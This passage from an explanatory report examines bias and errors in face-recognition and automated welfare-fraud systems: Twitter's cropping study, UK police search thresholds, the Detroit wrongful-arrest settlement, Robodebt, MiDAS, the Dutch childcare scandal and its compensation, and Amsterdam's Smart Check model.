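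Companies later withdrew or restricted some of the products they had repaired. In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales to police. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) looked for commercial services that could predict gender and age. By then, Microsoft's service no longer offered gender classification, though Amazon's and Clarifai's still did.

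### Face analysis in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no recent repeat of *Gender Shades* on the commercial classifiers that remain, so nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how large the gaps are now. Newer studies address related questions. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) compared five commercial services on whether two photos showed the same person. Face++ and Luxand were markedly less accurate than the other three, which included Amazon. All five did worse on athletes photographed at sporting events than on celebrities, another sign that these systems look more accurate when they are tested on good portraits.

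In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a face classifier correctly recognised at least 97% of men and women across a range of facial expressions. That is far better than the worst results of 2017, but the faces were computer-generated and the paper reports results by expression, not skin tone.

Developers can now also ask questions about a face using general models that accept both images and text. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested several small open models, including one from Microsoft, with questions such as whether the person in a photo looked polite. In every model, the probability of a "yes" differed across ten skin tones by more than chance would explain, though the statistical test does not show that the differences are large. Because a question like this has no correct answer, an audit that counts errors would miss these differences.

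### Twitter and the cropped faces

From 2018, Twitter used an algorithm to crop photos into previews. It had learned from recordings of people's eye movements to predict where viewers would look first, and it cropped the photo around that point. In September 2020, users noticed that it often seemed to prefer white faces. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes a photo of Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell whose preview showed only McConnell. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, Twitter replied that it had tested the system for bias before launch but should have published how it did so.

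A few striking examples can't establish a pattern, so three of the company's researchers ran a larger test. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, placed photos of two celebrities from different groups side by side and recorded which person the algorithm favored. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. Without bias, each group would win half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the differences from 50%:

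| Comparison | Group favored | Points above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 |

In the comparison by race, white people won 54% of the time and Black people 46%, an impact ratio of 0.85, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for Black women against white women was about 0.75, which would fail it.

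The racial preference also depended on the setup. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately instead of side by side, the preference among men flipped in favor of Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. Lighter skin stands out against dark backgrounds, which most of the celebrity photos had, and the researchers offer this as a possible but unproven explanation. The preference for women over men did not change. Users had also complained that the algorithm cropped to women's bodies, but the study found little sign of this. In 100 photos of each sex, no more than three crops missed the head, and those landed on things like the number on a sports shirt.

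Yee and colleagues traced part of the disparity to the algorithm always choosing the single highest-scoring point in a photo. Two people often had almost equal scores, so a tiny difference decided who appeared, and everyone who posted the same photo got the same crop. Choosing at random among the high-scoring points would have reduced the disparity. The researchers still recommended abandoning the method, because even with equal rates, users would be unable to decide how they appeared.

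Twitter agreed that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people". In May 2021 it began showing photos of standard proportions in full on phones. Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* reports that the website followed in November, although Twitter still cropped pictures in link previews and tweets embedded on other sites. Nobody needed to measure whether the disparity had narrowed for the uncropped photos, because the algorithm no longer chose between the people in them. The change made Twitter's feed a little less neat, but few of the systems in this report are so easy to give up. A hospital that drops its software, for example, still has to decide which patients get a nurse.

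Twitter's decision to publish the study was unusual, because organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Twitter also released the code and, in the summer of 2021, held a week-long "bias bounty", a contest that paid outsiders to find further harms. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winner showed the algorithm favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely picked people with white hair and that it preferred English text to Arabic in memes. The company's earlier study had examined only race and gender.

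In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril praised Twitter's openness but thought the contest fell far short of addressing algorithmic bias. Twitter had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm rather than the ones that rank posts or target ads. Five winners shared $7,000 and the other 25 or so entrants got nothing, while the average reward for a single security flaw was over $10,000. Twitter was also already phasing out the cropper, so the findings mattered more to other companies that used the same eye-tracking data than to Twitter's own users.

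Twitter planned to use the contest's scoring system in its own risk assessments and to examine more of its algorithms. But VentureBeat reported that the company dismissed the entire ethics team behind the contest in November 2022. According to Fortune (2023), this happened less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive.

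## What has been done about errors in police face recognition?

In 2024, UK police chiefs ordered a change that greatly reduced the bias in their national face-search system, then reversed it a month later because it gave officers fewer leads. In Detroit, where police are known to have wrongly arrested three people after false matches, a legal settlement now restricts what officers can do with a match. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether wrongful arrests have fallen as a result. Face-matching errors can be more serious than those *Gender Shades* found, because a wrong match can make an innocent person a suspect.

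### How a search produces candidates

A detective usually starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, phone or doorbell. The software scores every photo in a database for similarity to the probe image and returns a ranked list of candidates. The police set the maximum length of the list and a threshold, the minimum score a photo needs to be included. Without a threshold, every search returns candidates, even if the person in the probe image isn't in the database and all the candidates are therefore wrong.

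The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured the effect of the threshold. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database, a system that forces across the UK share. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the test. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had another photo in its test database and 3,914 for people who did not. The false positive identification rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned anyone.

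| Threshold | Person in the database: search finds them | Person not in the database: search returns someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Suppose police run 1,000 searches with photos like these, and half are for people in the database. At a threshold of 0.85, 487 searches find the right person and one of the other 500 returns a stranger. At 0.70, 499 find the right person and 163 return only strangers. Lowering the threshold produces 12 more correct leads, but also 162 more searches in which every candidate is wrong.

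### Who gets the false matches

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. An audit that asked only whether it could find people would therefore have found almost no difference between groups. The differences appeared in searches for people who were not in the database, where the false positive identification rates were:

| Group | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
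|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the rates for white people are close to zero, but the difference between white people and the other two groups is far larger than chance would explain. At 0.70, the ratio falls to less than five to one, while the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57. Reporting only the ratio would make the lower threshold look fairer.

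A false match puts someone else in the database at risk, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. White men made up 69% of the arrests it used and Asian men 7%. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would be 29% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list and Asian men 27%.

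The laboratory also found that whom police search for can affect the balance of candidates more than the software's bias does. In 2025, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those whom South Wales officers selected for face checks on the spot, compared with about 7% of the population, according to figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

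These percentages all come from a test, not from real police work. The probe images were mostly sharp photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The test database held about 180,000 images, with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex, while the real one holds about 19 million. A bigger database contains more people who look like the person in the probe image, and a blurred image can lower the score of a correct match.

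### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the test results came out. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed this history from documents obtained by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a newsroom within the campaign group Liberty. Home Office tests in 2022 had found more wrong matches for women and uneven results by race. In September 2024, the chiefs learned that the laboratory had found more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold.

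The higher threshold reduced the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex.

The fall to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false positives and less than 2% of the correct matches. Real searches may have lost far more correct matches because their images are worse, but many of the candidates that disappeared may also have been the wrong people. The police have not published how many turned out to be right, which is needed to judge the decision.

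Raising the threshold reduces false matches for people in every group, so it is not levelling down. It harms victims whose attackers go unidentified as a result, and at very high thresholds that harm may be uneven. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. At 0.85, the rates for Black and white people were almost equal, at about 97%.

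The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test suggests it was about 0.80 or lower. It reports that the software at its operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database, and in the laboratory's results the software did so only at thresholds in that range. More recent figures also suggest a permissive setting. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a face-recognition vendor's account of an official inspection, reports that UK police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match.

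### What the government did instead

When it published the results on December 4, 2025, the Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It argued that existing checks protected the public. A trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and officers are supposed to find other evidence before they act. The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system.

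The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, was told about the bias only the week before its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, responded publicly. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Keaney called the delay "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The association of elected commissioners who oversee local forces was harsher, saying the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

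The inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, showed that the human checks were less reliable than the Home Office had suggested. Bot Mutiny, relying on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence and needs further inquiries before they act on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with images that were blurred or contained several faces. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on face recognition, replied that forces remained committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

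Nobody has published a reliable count of the people harmed. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, but the number of people police had questioned after a wrong match was unknown. In March 2026, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the home secretary, raised allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after false matches. One of the arrests came after the laboratory's report. The committee asked how the government tracked such arrests and how many there had been.

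### The replacement algorithm

The new algorithm comes from the French company Idemia. The Home Office originally expected it to be in use in 2026, but announced that November in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces would be able to introduce it "from next year". This implies that most were still using the old one.

That announcement also describes the replacement as "without bias". The ministry had earlier claimed only that the new software can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation. The difference matters because the old software also had such a setting, at least for false positives. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found that the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but forces objected to the higher threshold that the chiefs had ordered. The parliamentary committee asked whether police would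 have to keep the new algorithm within its unbiased settings or could choose others. If police can choose, forces that want more leads could lower the threshold again.

A better algorithm can still help if it keeps finding the right people at a threshold that excludes most of the wrong ones. Even a newer version of the old software might have helped. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the tested version dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had updated it several times since. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* describes an earlier test of the live cameras used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, and that test also found settings with no significant difference between groups.

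As of late 2026, the government was still only planning to pass a law on police use of face recognition, require independent bias tests and create a new watchdog. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, which would be a much stronger remedy than reissued guidance.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In the United States, the best-known face recognition errors have led to arrests. Private systems, including the cameras in Rite Aid's shops, have also caused problems, but a police match can lead to someone being jailed.

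In October 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched a database of photos with a still from the store's security video. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the search returned 243 candidates, and that an old driver's license photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, ranked ninth. An examiner judged it the best match. A Detroit detective then put the photo in a lineup for a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person, and the contractor picked Williams. In January 2020, police arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

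The lineup depended on the face-recognition match, so it wasn't independent evidence. The software finds people who look like the culprit, so a witness who sees one of them beside five less similar people will tend to pick that person, guilty or not. Something similar happened to Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The victim had picked her photo from a lineup after a face-recognition search returned it. By then, a match was already only an investigative lead under Detroit's policy.

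The settlement that Williams reached with the city in June 2024 therefore covers lineups as well as matches. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, its main terms are:

- Police may not arrest someone based only on a face-recognition result, or on a photo lineup held directly after one.
- Before putting someone found by a search into a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
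- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, and the city paid Williams $300,000. The agreement's rules should make it harder for a wrong candidate to be charged with a crime, but unlike a higher threshold, they don't reduce the number of wrong candidates.

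Whether they have done so is unknown. No published study appears to compare arrests in Detroit before and after the settlement, and counting known wrongful arrests would not answer the question. Only three are known from the years before the settlement, including Michael Oliver's in 2019, so a few years without one could easily be chance. A better test would be to check a sample of case files to see whether police had obtained independent evidence before each lineup or arrest.

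The national count of wrongful arrests is also probably too low, because police do not always tell defendants that they used face recognition. The Washington Post had found at least eight by January 2025, and more have come to light since. In one later case, according to a CaraComp headline, a grandmother spent about six months in jail after a wrong match.

### What police gain from the technology

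Police say face recognition helps them solve crimes they would otherwise solve slowly or not at all. The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which searches identified people in minutes instead of about 14 days. Police can also use it to identify missing or dead people. The national database's 2021 software upgrade, which later proved biased, returned seven times as many correct matches as the previous version in Home Office tests.

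Most official figures on crime come from the use of live cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The Home Office credits cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Overall crime there was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras found wanted people. The evidence that the cameras reduced crime is weaker, because the Home Office's announcement gives no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras.

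The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports a lower figure for searches of stored images. A review of 4,006 searches, some of them in a separate database of child abuse images, found evidence of 81 positive matches, or about 2%. The searches could still be worthwhile, since each takes little time and one match may identify a dangerous offender. The low match rate also shows why the share of searches that return a candidate is a poor measure of what a lower threshold gains. Police would need to count how many of the extra candidates were the right person, and how many innocent people they investigated to find out.

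## How did automated benefit-fraud systems harm so many people, and what did repair involve?

In the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan, government agencies used software to look for people they might have overpaid, then left those people to prove that they owed nothing. Many couldn't, often because nobody would explain the accusation, and the agencies took their money. The software made this possible on a large scale, but the harsh rules came from officials and the law. Stopping the systems took between two and seven years, and repair has been slower. In mid-2026 thousands of Dutch parents were still waiting for decisions, and Australia's main compensation payments were not due to begin until that autumn.

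### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government covers part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for low-income families. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so it is normal for parents to owe something back. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the benefit, began using a "risk classification model" to score how likely applications were to be inaccurate. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and those without it got higher scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on reports by the Dutch data protection authority and parliament.

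The model also adjusted itself as results came in, which can create a feedback loop. When officials investigate more foreign parents, they will find more mistakes by those parents, and the model can then rate foreign parents as riskier because of those mistakes.

When a score was high, the authority immediately suspended the family's payments and had an official review the file. But Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* points out that the official had no information about why the score was high. The review therefore could not check the basis for the score.

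Officials and the law determined what happened next. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid if a childcare contract lacked a signature or a parent paid their own share late. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. The poorest families had received the most, so they owed the most, often tens of thousands of euros. If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and wanted more than €3,000 back, it automatically assumed intent or gross negligence, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Officials also had a reason to be severe, because the fraud unit had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its methods.

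Parents who asked which document was missing or which figure was wrong often got no answer, so they could not correct a small mistake or appeal properly. Some lost their jobs or homes.

The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and press coverage turned the affair into a national scandal in 2018. The authority removed nationality from the model that year and stopped using the model in 2020. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned a month later. It is unclear how many of the families the model picked out, because the authority also found suspects in other ways. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

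### Robodebt's averaging error

Australia's scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, applied a simple rule to tax records and used no machine learning. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid them over the whole year. If that total didn't match the income the person had reported, and the person didn't explain the difference, the system divided it evenly across the fortnights.

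Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses their job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the system | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
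| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due according to the system | A$0 | A$50 |

The system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, so it assigns a debt of A$5,850 to a person who owes nothing. Robodebt typically added a 10% penalty, which brings the total to A$6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, and some of the overpayments were real. Employers only had to name the financial year in which someone worked. If this employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have spread the money over the right 13 fortnights, and averaging would have worked here too.

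The government set up a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, which reported in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff at the benefits department had previously handled such mismatches by picking about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person, and asking the employer for details if necessary. Robodebt left that work to the person, who might need payslips from five years earlier, even though the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. Letters went to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer checked. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online.

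Officials could have foreseen what would happen from the 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact. By January 27, 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### Why Robodebt lasted so long

In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing that proposal.

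Public alarm came in December 2016, three months after the full launch. It came from people with plainly wrong debts, the press and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. But the anti-corruption body found that a second official had intentionally misled that investigation. According to the royal commission's overview, reposted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), officials falsely told the Ombudsman that they had adjusted the process to meet the lawyers' concerns.

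The government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, said parts of the process broke the law. This was nearly three years after the first public complaints and five years after the first legal warning.

Counts of the people affected differ. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, gives an estimate of about 450,000, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The lowest figure is probably lower because it leaves out people who received a debt but paid none of it.

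### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched its system, MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Sometimes MiDAS created the mismatch itself by spreading a worker's pay evenly over a three-month quarter, as a federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Robodebt made the same error over a longer period.

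MiDAS then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which people who had stopped claiming had little reason to check. If no answer arrived within 10 days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Unlike a Robodebt notice, which claimed that a person owed money, a MiDAS fraud finding was an accusation of lying, which state law punished severely. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, so a person who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

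Claimants and their lawyers raised the alarm and went to court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that year. It then reviewed its past decisions, and in its first results, in 2016, it reversed 93% of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. A fuller review in 2017 found that 85% of 40,195 such cases were wrong. The agency also found errors in 44% of the 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part. In all, about 44,000 of nearly 63,000 fraud findings were mistaken, a false discovery rate of about 70%. These figures come from the agency itself, which had no reason to exaggerate its errors.

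### Was the policy at fault, or the software?

There are good reasons for the view that the software only carried out cruel policies. Australian officials ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, which also raised debts from tax records when people didn't respond. In the Netherlands, removing nationality from the model would have changed which families officials investigated, but a family with a missing signature would still have had to repay everything.

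The Dutch government's test of who deserves compensation also supports this view. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the minister in charge of the repair, lists five signs that officials had treated a parent with prejudice. They include stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanding too many documents, and cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. All five concern how the authority handled the case, not whether the model had selected the parent.

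But automation also contributed to the harm. At its peak, Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files staff had previously reviewed in a year. The package that included it was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and those savings depended on leaving staff out of the process. In Michigan, the error rate was almost twice as high when the computer decided alone as when people were involved, though even with people it was 44%. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how much human involvement helped.

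The Dutch model also caused a separate harm by selecting people partly by nationality, which is discrimination even if the investigation that follows is fair. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that scoring people by their risk of breaking rules is discriminatory by nature, however good the data, because it judges individuals by their resemblance to past offenders. Amnesty wants governments to ban the practice in social security, policing and migration. These three cases can't support so broad a conclusion, since none of them combined a carefully built model with fair rules. Amsterdam later attempted the carefully built model.

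On balance, the software caused so many mistakes, while the policies made each one so damaging. With Robodebt the two are hard to separate, because a correct calculation required people's earnings for each fortnight, and the scheme existed to avoid the work of collecting them. A standard bias audit might also have missed the problem, because averaging was wrong for anyone with uneven earnings, whatever their race or sex. Checking a random sample of debts against payslips would have found it quickly.

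### Refunds and settlements in Australia and Michigan

To repair this kind of harm, the state has to cancel the wrong decisions and return the money, which it can often do from its own records. It may also have to compensate people for what followed, such as lost homes, illness and years of fear, but its records contain little information about those.

Australia refunded people fairly quickly. In 2020 it cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and it paid most refunds late that year. Compensating people for the harm has taken much longer. A court approved the first class-action settlement in June 2021, and people received about A$112 million in September 2022. *Robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, the agency that now runs benefits, explains that the payments resembled the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid. The payments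 therefore did not compensate people for distress.

That settlement also came before the royal commission revealed that officials had misled investigators. The victims' lawyers appealed, and on June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. Services Australia expects fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). People who want their individual losses assessed must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped averaging incomes.

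Another weakness of the new settlement is that people had to register or get nothing. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave a deadline of March 6, 2026, although the administrators accepted late registrations until May 15. About 125,000 people registered, according to Garbutt-Young, or 28% of the estimated 450,000 affected. Some of the others may have been ineligible or may not have wanted to reopen the matter, but some may not have seen the notices. These went out by post, email, text message and online inbox, and former claimants had already missed debt letters sent to old addresses and unchecked accounts. Shared equally, the A$475 million would come to A$3,800 for each person who registered.

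Compensation can help people less than intended if it counts as income and reduces their benefits. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements* commits the government to new laws to prevent this, though the government planned to legislate for the income tax exemption only some time before mid-2027.

According to Garbutt-Young, Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the whole package was supposed to save. Few individuals have faced consequences. The anti-corruption commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer them for prosecution because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development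 as a minister and later became prime minister.

In Michigan, the agency refunded about $21 million after its review. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The state fought it up to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. The money went to about 3,000 people, a small fraction of those whose fraud findings the agency had reversed, partly because the law gave people little time to bring a claim against the state.

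### The Dutch compensation scheme

The Dutch scheme is far more generous, and it has struggled for much longer. Parents had to ask for an assessment. Those who qualify receive at least €30,000, help with debts and other support, and they can claim more if their losses were higher. The most detailed official figures come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's written answers to the lower house of parliament that March.

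Nearly 70,000 parents had gone through the full assessment, and by the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 people as victims, who received about €40,400 on average. A family that used every part of the scheme except the claim for extra losses got about €117,500 in money and support, according to an earlier answer to the Dutch House of Representatives. The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government had made €11.6 billion available for it.

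The first problem was accuracy. To pay people quickly, the government began with a short check, but it wrongly told 14,805 parents that they weren't victims. The full assessment later recognised these parents, who make up about a third of all recognised victims.

Delay was the other major problem. When the compensation office missed its legal deadlines, parents could ask a judge to set a new one. Judges did so 17,937 times, and the office missed the new deadline in 14,083 of those cases, or 79%. Each missed deadline could cost the state a penalty payment. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that these penalties no longer effectively motivated the office to decide on time. The minister admitted in the letter to parliament that the system could not cope with so many parents and that the law had therefore been broken.

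Claims for extra losses have been especially slow. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied, and the government expected about 26,000 in total. The original committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue, so the government is moving parents to faster routes, including one that pays standard amounts for each kind of loss. After six months, about 2,300 parents had chosen that route and about 75 of them had signed a settlement. The government still aimed to finish paying everyone by the end of 2027, which looks optimistic.

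Some critics think the scheme also paid too many people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Part of the dispute concerns parents who lost the benefit for not answering letters. If the authority could not show that it had written to them, assessors could count that in the parents' favor, but its mailing records later became available. The minister called NRC's account wrong and incomplete because the records show only that a standard letter was sent, not how the parent replied. Settling the question would require reassessing every parent, which the government has ruled out so that families can be sure of keeping their money. The true number is therefore likely to remain unknown.

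The Dutch compensation scheme also leaves gaps that money can't easily close. About 1,700 affected parents abroad were receiving support in mid-2026, and some countries may cut a family's benefits because of the compensation. The minister considers it unrealistic to negotiate exemptions with each country. In 2021 Amnesty complained that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination. When members of parliament asked how many victims had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it could not give a number.

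### Refunds that nobody had to claim

The Dutch state later chose a simpler remedy for a smaller scandal at its student finance agency, DUO. From 2012, DUO used a risk score to help decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the higher grant for living away from their parents. The score used the student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. These factors acted as proxies for migrant background, so the agency investigated students with that background disproportionately often. Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023, and the agency soon stopped using the score. In 2024, an investigation for the government found indirect discrimination.

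That November the government announced it would refund fines and reclaimed grants to more than 10,000 current and former students, at a cost of about €61 million. The students did not have to apply or prove that they had lived where they said. Some of them had probably broken the rules, but the government accepted refunding them too because the agency had chosen them for investigation unlawfully. The refunds did not cover further losses, such as those of a student who had dropped out because of the debt.

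The childcare authority could not simply have copied this, because its files did not show who had lost a home or a job, and more than a third of the parents who came forward did not qualify as victims. But about 60% of those who did qualify ended up with exactly the €30,000 minimum after a full assessment, so years of individual calculation did not change the amount they received.

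## Why did Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model fail?

Amsterdam designed Smart Check to pick out faulty welfare applications without repeating the childcare benefits scandal. City staff chose a model they could inspect, found a bias against foreigners in early tests and seemed to have removed it. But when they tried the system on real applicants in 2023, it led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreigners. The city stopped the project that November. The threshold for flagging applications was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations, but it is still unclear why the bias changed direction.

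### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can refer it to the enforcement department. Investigators there can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article came from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

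In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first decision. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find errors in a larger share of them, and reduce bias. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that calculates a score by adding up each feature's contribution. Staff could therefore see whether, for example, an applicant's assets or earlier benefits had raised the score. The model used 15 features, including the number of addresses the city had on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

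An application that scored above 0.56 got a flag. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a national list of government algorithms, explains that one enforcement employee then checked whether the flag made sense. If it did, a second one investigated, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, staff had labelled over half of these cases worth investigating, although they normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The training cases were therefore not typical of applicants, most of whom are never investigated. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff had judged foreigners more harshly, the model could learn to do the same.

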